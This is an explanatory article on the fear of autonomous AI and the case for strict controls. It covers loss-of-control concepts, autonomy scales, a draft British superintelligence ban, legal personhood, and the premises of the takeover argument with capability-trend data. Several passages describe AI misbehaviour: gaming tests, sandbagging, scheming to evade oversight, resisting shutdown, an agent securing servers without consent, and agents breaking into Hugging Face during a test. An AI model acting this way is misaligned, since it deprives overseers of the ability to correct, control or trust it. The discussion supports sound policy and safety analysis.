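# The Fear of Autonomous AI and the Case for Strict Controls on Its Development

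## The fear and the range of responses to it

The fear of autonomous AI is the concern that AI systems able to act on their own could escape human control, and that people might be unable to regain it. Computer scientists have voiced this fear since the 1950s. It became a political issue in the 2020s, when companies began selling systems that carry out long tasks unsupervised and several said they intended to build machines more capable than any person. Some people who share the fear want governments to license, pause or prohibit the most advanced AI development. Many others who share it prefer rules that tighten as evidence of danger grows. Some prominent researchers and politicians think the danger is remote or that the benefits matter more.

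### How a model becomes an agent

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. Developers find the numbers by training the model. For a language model, a program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of these corrections, the model produces fluent prose and working code, although no programmer wrote rules for either. Developers then score whole answers, either by having people choose between two replies or by having a program check whether code runs, and adjust the parameters further to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).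 Many laws and proposals use it as a rough stand-in for how powerful a model is likely to be.

Developers choose the training data and how the model's outputs are scored, and training produces the behaviour. They cannot yet reliably infer a model's tendencies from its parameters, the way an engineer might learn what a program does by reading its code, so they have to run the model and observe its behaviour.

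A model on its own only returns an output. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Software treats some of the model's output as commands (run a search, run a program, send a message), carries them out, and feeds the results back in as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Autonomy is the degree to which the system chooses its steps, goals or resources without human direction.

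Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended. A briefing from the UK's House of Lords Library for a January 2026 debate describes one cause, goal misspecification, in which the objectives developers set lead a system towards goals they did not intend. For example, if developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, training may favour code that passes the tests but does nothing useful. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. A more worrying case is what researchers call "scheming", in which a misaligned system evades human oversight to reach its goal. It might do this by "sandbagging", or underperforming on a test so that the testers underrate its abilities.

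Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ, and a law would have to pick one. The House of Lords Library describes a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in *all* cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a release from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, sets the bar at outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A ban on the second kind of system would take effect sooner, perhaps by years, since a machine could pass it while still failing at a good many things that people do easily. The word also has a looser political use. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, a term that President Trump prefers, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape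 human control?*

### Passive and active loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, distinguishes a passive form from an active one, and the House of Lords Library summarises both.

Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing AI systems properly. Decisions may become too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to check. People may also trust automated decisions more than they should (automation bias), or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. For example, a lender's staff might approve whatever the system recommends for years, until nobody there can assess a loan without it. The staff would then have lost the means to overrule the system, even though it never resisted them.

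Active loss of control happens when an AI system itself undermines human control. Someone may have designed it to do so, either to cause harm or to protect the system from interference. It can also happen unintentionally, through misalignment, and the case for strict controls centres on this possibility.

A rule against one form may do little about the other. Halting the training of larger models would not stop a bank or ministry from placing too much trust in the systems it already has. Requiring a human to approve each decision offers little protection against a system that can deceive that person.

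At the start of 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed the active form was beyond existing systems, which could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, that would change. It also quoted the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which had found in December 2025 that some of the capabilities needed to evade control were improving. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report still held that current systems could not cause a loss of control. That edition came out before AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test run by OpenAI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, takes such incidents as proof that companies have "already lost control of their products". This stretches the term, because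 a developer may still be able to switch off a system that has got past a restriction.

### From Turing to the statements of 2023 and 2025

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are older than the computer. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a study of whether the law should ever treat AI as a person, traces the theme from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) to Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics". Asimov devised these laws for fiction in the 1940s, and they require robots to protect and obey people.

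In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking began, it would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, gave a reason why this might go badly. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This problem is now called misalignment. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how the change could be sudden. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine still, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; the usual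 term now is recursive self-improvement. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

For half a century the argument took place largely among philosophers, a few computer scientists and a small circle of enthusiasts, but it spread as the models improved. In March 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of the three leading developers of the time: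 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement contained no specific measures, which helps to explain how both people who build the technology and people who want it stopped could sign it.

On 16 October 2025 Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used an annual speech on threats to the country to warn that AI systems acting on their own might one day "evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. McCallum said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was, on the whole, an optimist about technology, but he thought it "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". He presented the loss of control as a problem to prepare for and reported no case of it happening.

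Six days later the Future of Life Institute released a text that does name a measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Hinton and Bengio signed again. The other signatories come from across the political spectrum and include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Richard Branson, Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hardin's list of notable signatories does not include the company heads who signed in 2023. The statement had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

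The text does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how public buy-in would be measured. On public buy-in, the institute cited its own poll, in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% is a better guide to public opinion, because the 95% appears to count everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people with no opinion.

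Official warnings grew sharper during 2026. In an October speech that also covered Russia, Iran, China and terrorism, MI5 chief McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, as Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported. Among the possible misuses of AI, McCallum worried most that terrorists might develop biological weapons, but also described AI as a risk in itself, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, went further, calling recursive self-improvement "imminent" and seeking mechanisms to keep AI capabilities from outrunning people's ability to oversee or control them.

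### The ladder of policy options

Governments can respond to all this with more or less force. The main options form a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Voluntary commitments: developers promise to take safety measures, and no court can hold them to the promise.
2. Transparency duties: the law obliges developers to disclose things such as their safety plans, test results and serious incidents, but leaves them free to build what they like.
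3. Duties triggered by capability: once a model crosses a set line, in training compute or in what it can do, its developer must test it, secure it and reduce the risks that the tests reveal.
4. Licensing: nobody may train or release a model above a set line without a regulator's prior approval.
5. Pause: all development above a set line stops for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold.
6. Prohibition: the law forbids a class of AI system outright, with no date on which the ban runs out.

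Graduated regulation covers the first three rungs, and strict controls begin with licensing. They differ in what a developer may do before the regulator has made a decision. On the third rung, a company that meets its duties can go ahead unless an official finds grounds to stop it and acts on them. Under licensing, the company must wait for approval and show that its system is safe enough. The distinction does not depend on severity, since an undemanding licence could cost a developer less than heavy testing duties.

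Some proposals come close to licensing. According to the House of Lords Library, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants compulsory testing before general-purpose systems go into use, reporting obligations for developers, and power for regulators to intervene when a model poses serious risks. This proposal is on the third rung, but it would become licensing if the law also barred release until a regulator had accepted the test results.

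Pause and prohibition can also be hard to tell apart, and signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence have read it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement sets no end date and would prohibit development until two demanding conditions are met, so it belongs among the strictest responses, as a prohibition that can be lifted.

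For most of this period, actual policy stayed near the least strict end of the range. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Britain and other governments backed a voluntary international code of conduct for developers, and at the start of 2026 Britain still had no statute specific to AI. Legislators there and in the United States have since taken up bills that would impose stricter controls. Some measures, such as making companies liable for harm or preparing emergency plans for a system that has escaped control, could accompany any of these responses.

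### The main camps

Supporters of strict controls include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. ControlAI is a nonprofit supported by more than 100 British parliamentarians, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 statement. In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who now leads the Future of Life Institute, called for licences both before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

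The heads of the leading developers accept that the danger is serious but continue to build the technology. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council that same month and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, which are among the less strict responses. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also keep development legal by default, though it wants binding law. Metreweli's position is closer to this group's than the alarm in the MI6 speech might suggest. Metreweli expected regulation to lag behind the technology and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing without waiting for a legal requirement.

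Yann LeCun, who pioneered the same methods as Hinton and Bengio, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, and several co-authors argued in 2023 that fears of an existential risk were overdone. The Trump administration has resisted controls for other reasons. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and Ratcliffe answered Metreweli's speech by pointing to what AI could do for disease research and food and water security.

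People in different camps can give similar estimates of the danger. Researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and Axios collected several: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Amodei and 10% to 20% from Hinton. Hinton dismisses all such numbers as gut feeling, and they don't all measure the same thing, since some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Hinton and Amodei give almost the same range, but Hinton signed a call for prohibition and Amodei runs a company developing frontier AI. Much of their disagreement must therefore be about what a halt would achieve and who would keep building if cautious developers stopped.

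## What makes an AI system autonomous

The fear of losing control of AI depends on what a system can do without people's direction or consent, and the word "autonomous" covers at least three such abilities. This fear requires much less than the kind of creature that politicians who want to ban superintelligence often describe. Senator Bernie Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced a bill to ban it in the British Parliament in September 2026, told colleagues it would be "an entity in its own right", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported.

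### Steps, goals and resources

An AI system may choose the steps towards a goal someone else has set. It may form its own goal, or change the one it has. Or it may obtain what it needs to keep running, such as computing time, money or access to machines, without the consent of the people responsible for it.

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website online. If the agent notices a fault, tries two repairs and keeps the one that works, it has chosen its own steps. If it later lets the site go down to pursue something else, its goal has changed. If the company cancels the project and the agent rents servers in the company's name to keep the site up, it has secured resources without consent while still pursuing the goal it was given.

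The fear of autonomous AI requires a system that people cannot cut off from power, money and access, because otherwise they could still stop it, however cleverly it plans. The system must also be skilled enough at choosing steps to reach that point. It does not need to form its own goals, because a badly chosen human goal is enough to make it dangerous, as Wiener warned in 1960. Systems that did form their own goals would be harder to predict and so more worrying.

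Some researchers draw the line at whether a system sets its own goals. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a 1990 model in which a level 1 system achieves set objectives, a level 2 system adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call a level 3 system "fully autonomous" if it lacks responsible human oversight. Their first argument against building one is that it might replace its assigned goal with one that is disastrous for humanity. But they also think level 2 autonomous weapons would pose an existential threat if nobody oversaw them, which suggests that their argument depends more on the lack of oversight than on the system developing its own objectives.

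### What it means to say that a system wants something

Like misalignment, these three kinds of autonomy require neither consciousness nor malice. The website agent could defy the company without feeling anything. What a system can do to people doesn't depend on whether it is a being in the moral sense, something they can wrong, although that does affect how they ought to treat it.

Even so, people who describe the danger constantly talk about what a system "wants". The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what such talk claims. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways to predict what something will do:

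- From the physical stance, you use its material make-up and the laws of physics.
- From the design stance, you assume it will work as designed. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, with no idea what is inside it.
- From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance is the practical one for a chess computer. An opponent can predict that the computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. On this account, saying that a system wants something means that its behaviour can be predicted in this way. Dennett thought people were free to choose a stance, but that whether it worked was an objective fact. Someone could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but that wouldn't help anyone predict anything they didn't already know.

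Dennett went further and held that any system this strategy predicts well really is a believer. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett called some computers intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, treating the stance as a useful strategy but denying that its success is evidence of real intentions. The fear of takeover does not depend on Dennett's stronger claim, because a correct prediction that a system will resist shutdown is alarming whether or not the system has real intentions. But the prediction has to be correct in circumstances nobody has yet observed. A description that fits an agent's behaviour in ordinary office work may fail when the agent has a chance to escape control, so the argument also needs evidence about how training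 shapes behaviour in new situations.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that this vocabulary misleads people about language models in particular. He does not object when someone says their phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody takes the remark seriously. Language models are different because their output is so human even though they work very differently from people. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a bare model calculates which words are likely to follow. In Shanahan's view, it no more knows who walked on the Moon than an encyclopedia does, because it has no access to an external reality that it could check its words against.

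This objection is stronger against the simple chatbots of 2022 than against today's agents. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message can check its output against something, and Shanahan left open that a more elaborate system might deserve words like "belief". A later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), notes that such words are also safer if people understand that the model is playing a role. Even so, *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) warns that people who see a mind in a model may form false expectations of it, because it is built so differently from a human. For example, someone told that an agent "wants to help" might assume it will stop when asked, as a helpful colleague would.

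### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For the agents themselves it adopts a newer scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. Their running example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

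1. Operator: the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a document when asked.
2. Collaborator: the two share out the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but regularly asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
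5. Observer: the agent produces the whole report alone. The user can watch the logs and has an emergency off switch, but no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an agent that can use only a calculator may have a lot if it runs unsupervised. Other researchers link the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, describes one by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI becomes more capable. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also depends partly on capability. Testers would first run an agent without help and then add help until it succeeded often enough, so an incompetent agent built to run alone would get a lower autonomy grade than its design implies.

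A more basic limit of the scale is that it measures how much control people have handed over to an agent, while the fear is that a system will take control for itself. Even a level 5 agent, the most autonomous on the scale, has a working off switch and so remains under human control. The scale comes closest to addressing the fear at level 4, where Feng and colleagues ask whether a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

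### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, software only displays the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of a program runs, which tool to use and with what inputs, and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

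"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, from accuracy to sustainability. Some effects are mixed. An agent that needs less guidance can save more time, for example, but people may then spend longer finding and fixing its mistakes. Risks to safety, privacy and security rise with autonomy. A factual error that would produce one bad sentence in a chatbot can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong actions. An outsider can hijack an agent and make it hand over confidential data. Developers can prevent some of these harms in advance as long as they control the code an agent can use, but they cannot foresee every breach made possible by code the agent writes itself.

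One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The computers were wrong, but they had no goal that conflicted with anyone's orders.

The case made by Mitchell and colleagues differs from the fear of takeover mainly because it rests mostly on unreliable software and misplaced trust. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can therefore accept it. Mitchell and colleagues mention runaway goals only in passing, citing the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that goes to catastrophic lengths to make paperclips. They also doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense. Their case supports a different remedy, keeping people in control of each agent, whatever happens to the training of larger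 models. The two arguments overlap where Mitchell and colleagues warn that unlimited freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but some researchers it cites argue that fully autonomous agents would help people understand human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Feng and colleagues suggest a more practical benefit. When information is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may make the result worse, and a fully autonomous agent, which they call level 5, would work without them. They too think the risks of such an agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they would consider using one in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

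### The tests in the British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and Sobel introduced it. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or displace the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not mention intelligence or autonomy, so a system that obeyed a hostile government perfectly would meet it if it were powerful enough.

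The draft uses autonomy to define some of its "precursors", which are signs of progress towards such a system or ways to speed up that progress. Four skills count as precursors when a system can exercise them "independently": breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology. A system has a skill independently if it can use it without meaningful human control over the important steps. Human involvement does not amount to such control if it is perfunctory, or if people only supply resources and access or carry out the system's directions.

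This test measures whether a system *could* choose its steps alone. A developer could not avoid it by making an agent ask for permission, although that would lower the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale. People who take orders from the system do not count as controlling it, so an agent could still be acting independently if it told someone to open a bank account and they did. The money skill comes close to the third kind of autonomy because it covers enough money to acquire infrastructure or staff, but it applies whether or not anyone consented.

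"Material autonomy" is a separate test for automated AI research, and it has two parts:

- The system determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No natural person has specified or approved these in advance of "each material stage".

The first part is easy to meet, since almost any research agent influences its methods, so whether a system fits the definition depends mostly on the second. The test for independence disregards perfunctory human involvement, but the second part has no such wording, so a laboratory might stay within the law if a researcher approved every stage without reading the plans. The draft also leaves "material stage" undefined, and a faulty cross-reference makes the definition refer to itself instead of to the passage on AI research. Parliament could easily correct the wording, but it would be harder to decide how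 much a person must understand before their approval counts.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another proposal it worked on with Sobel, includes autonomy in its definition of superintelligence. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The obedient weapon would probably fall outside this definition.

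### Four hard cases

| Case | Chooses steps | Sets goals | Secures resources without consent | "Independently" | "Material autonomy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trading algorithm | Within narrow limits | No | No | Arguably, for obtaining money | No |
| Coding agent left to run for a day | Yes | Subgoals only | Only if it exceeds its permissions | Depends on its skills | Possibly, if it does AI research |
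| Team of agents that sets its own subgoals | Yes | Subgoals, which may drift | Only if it exceeds its permissions | Depends on its skills | Probably, if it does AI research without human approval |

A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, so independence from a user is not enough to make something dangerous. Dennett counted it as an intentional system, though a minimal one. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that attributing goals to something adds to an explanation only if it unites behaviour that has no common mechanism, as when an animal seeks food in many ways in response to different cues. A thermostat has one mechanism, which explains everything it does. It also falls outside the British draft, which applies only to systems that adapt in ways their developers did not fully specify.

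Dennett imagined improving a thermostat until it could see people shivering and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. This device would obtain its own resources, but with the owner's money and consent. It would start to resemble what people fear only if it kept buying fuel after the owner tried to stop it.

A trading algorithm can do great damage without any such resistance. Chesterman's example is one that can wipe a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. The firm sets the goal and can switch the algorithm off, but perhaps too late to prevent the damage. This is closer to passive than to active loss of control. A trading model that learns from data might still meet the draft's test for obtaining money, because it directs financial assets without anyone directing each trade. The firm would reply that its strategy and risk limits amount to meaningful human control. A court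 would have to decide whether the important steps are the individual trades or the strategy behind them.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program faster and leaves it alone for a day. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent is at level 4 if it stops to ask for a password and at level 5 if the developer has no way to answer. Mitchell and colleagues' table would put it in the top category because it writes and runs new code, but their written definition counts it as fully autonomous only if it can go beyond set constraints. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but by the table's looser criterion they are. The agent has permission to work all day, but not to take another team's computing time when its own runs out. If it took that time, it would be securing resources without consent, even though its goal is harmless. If the program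 it is improving trains AI models, the draft also raises the question of whether one approval in the morning covers every stage of the day's work.

The distinction between steps and goals becomes less clear when agents work in a team. A lead agent told to correct a database might assign another agent to get access to old records, which is a step for the lead agent but the whole goal for the other. After several rounds of delegation, the team may be pursuing things that no person asked for, even though no agent has abandoned its instructions. Whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 "went rogue" therefore depends partly on whether one considers what the team pursued or what each agent was told to do.

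Scales that grade agents one at a time also have a weakness when agents work in teams. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so an agent that consults its AI supervisor before every action is rated low in autonomy, even if no human is watching either of them. The British draft is stricter about AI research, because only approval from a natural person counts.

### AI as a legal person

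Legal personhood could give AI systems some of this independence directly. Chesterman writes that an entity may be granted personhood because it is useful, as with companies, or because the entity deserves it. States have already extended personhood to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so they could extend it to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

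Chesterman thinks governments should not make AI systems legal persons for now, mainly because doing so could shield those responsible for harm. A manufacturer could tell the victims of a self-driving car to claim against the car, which owns nothing. Commerce doesn't need the change either, because the law can already hold people to contracts that software makes on their behalf.

Giving the car its own money would meet the objection about compensation, but it would make shutdown harder. A system that can own property can lawfully pay for its own computing time. If it also had a right to go on existing, its operator might have to win a court case before switching it off, perhaps during an emergency. Not every form of personhood would go this far. Courts can dissolve companies, which are legal persons, and Chesterman cites a few writers who would put robots on trial, with reprogramming or destruction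 among the punishments. Even so, a trial would then have to take place before the machine could be stopped. People who fear a loss of control therefore have more reason to oppose rights to property and continued existence than to oppose merely allowing a system to be sued.

The opposing worry is that some AI systems may have interests, or come to have them, and that people will mistreat them. Advocates of AI rights argue that it would be unjust to deny moral and legal status to a machine that reasons and communicates just as people do. The law once treated slaves as property and has since extended legal personhood more widely. Chesterman finds this comparison dangerous because it risks trivialising the achievement of human rights and overlooks the difference between feeling something and simulating it. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* describes the opposite risk, that people might devote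 care and legal protection to systems that have no interests, at the expense of animals with a stronger claim. A model's own statements are weak evidence either way, since a system trained on human writing can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not it has any.

These two worries conflict less than they seem to. Laws against cruelty protect animals without making them legal persons, and they don't prevent anyone from restraining a dangerous dog. An operator can also shut down an AI system but keep its parameters, so that people could restart it if they later decided they had wronged it. ControlAI's draft would generally rule this out for superintelligence, because after a conviction the court would have to order the model destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence.

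## The argument that autonomous AI could take control from people

The case for strict controls starts with a forecast about technology and ends with a demand on governments. Its supporters put it in many ways. The six premises below, and their numbering, are a reconstruction from several versions:

1. Developers will soon build AI that can outmatch people at gaining and keeping power, unless someone stops them.
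2. Present methods cannot ensure that the goals of such a system are the intended ones.
3. A system with unintended goals would have reason to gain power and resist correction.
4. People could not regain control afterwards.
5. Developers and rival states will not hold back unaided.
6. Governments should therefore impose binding limits before anyone has proved the danger.

Premises 1 to 4 explain how people could lose control for good, but they do not determine what to do about it. Someone who accepts all four could still oppose strict controls because they trust developers to stop in time. Because the loss would be permanent, strict controls may also appeal to people who think it unlikely that all four premises are true.

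*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out one of the most detailed versions of the argument. This version also has six premises, though not the same six, and Carlsmith gave a probability for each.

### Premise 1: AI that can outmatch people

A system could take power without being better than people at everything. Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also plan using a model of the world that is accurate enough to show what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

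There is no obvious reason AI would stop at human ability. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, cites the program AlphaGo Zero. It started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat any human three days later. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times, and nobody can practise taking over a country that way. Evidence about current systems is therefore more useful than the comparison with games.

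One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

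Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It then grew faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was 3.6 months. If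 that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year in about 20 months.

Several analysts have examined how reliable these figures are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early progress look less impressive but does not affect the recent gains, which are at longer task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could therefore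 be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. In addition, as of January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months at the current doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

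The gap may arise because developers can train a model most easily on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added tasks that call for judgement to METR's tests. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. Gaining and keeping power depends heavily on judgement, so these results count against the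 word "soon" in premise 1.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to keep the word is that AI now helps to improve AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

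METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

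Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as two separate forecasts. AI may soon do all AI research, and progress may then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident of the former but only moderately more confident of the latter, because better models must get through a loop:

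- A better model supplies more research labour.
- More labour produces more research only if there is enough computing power to run the experiments.
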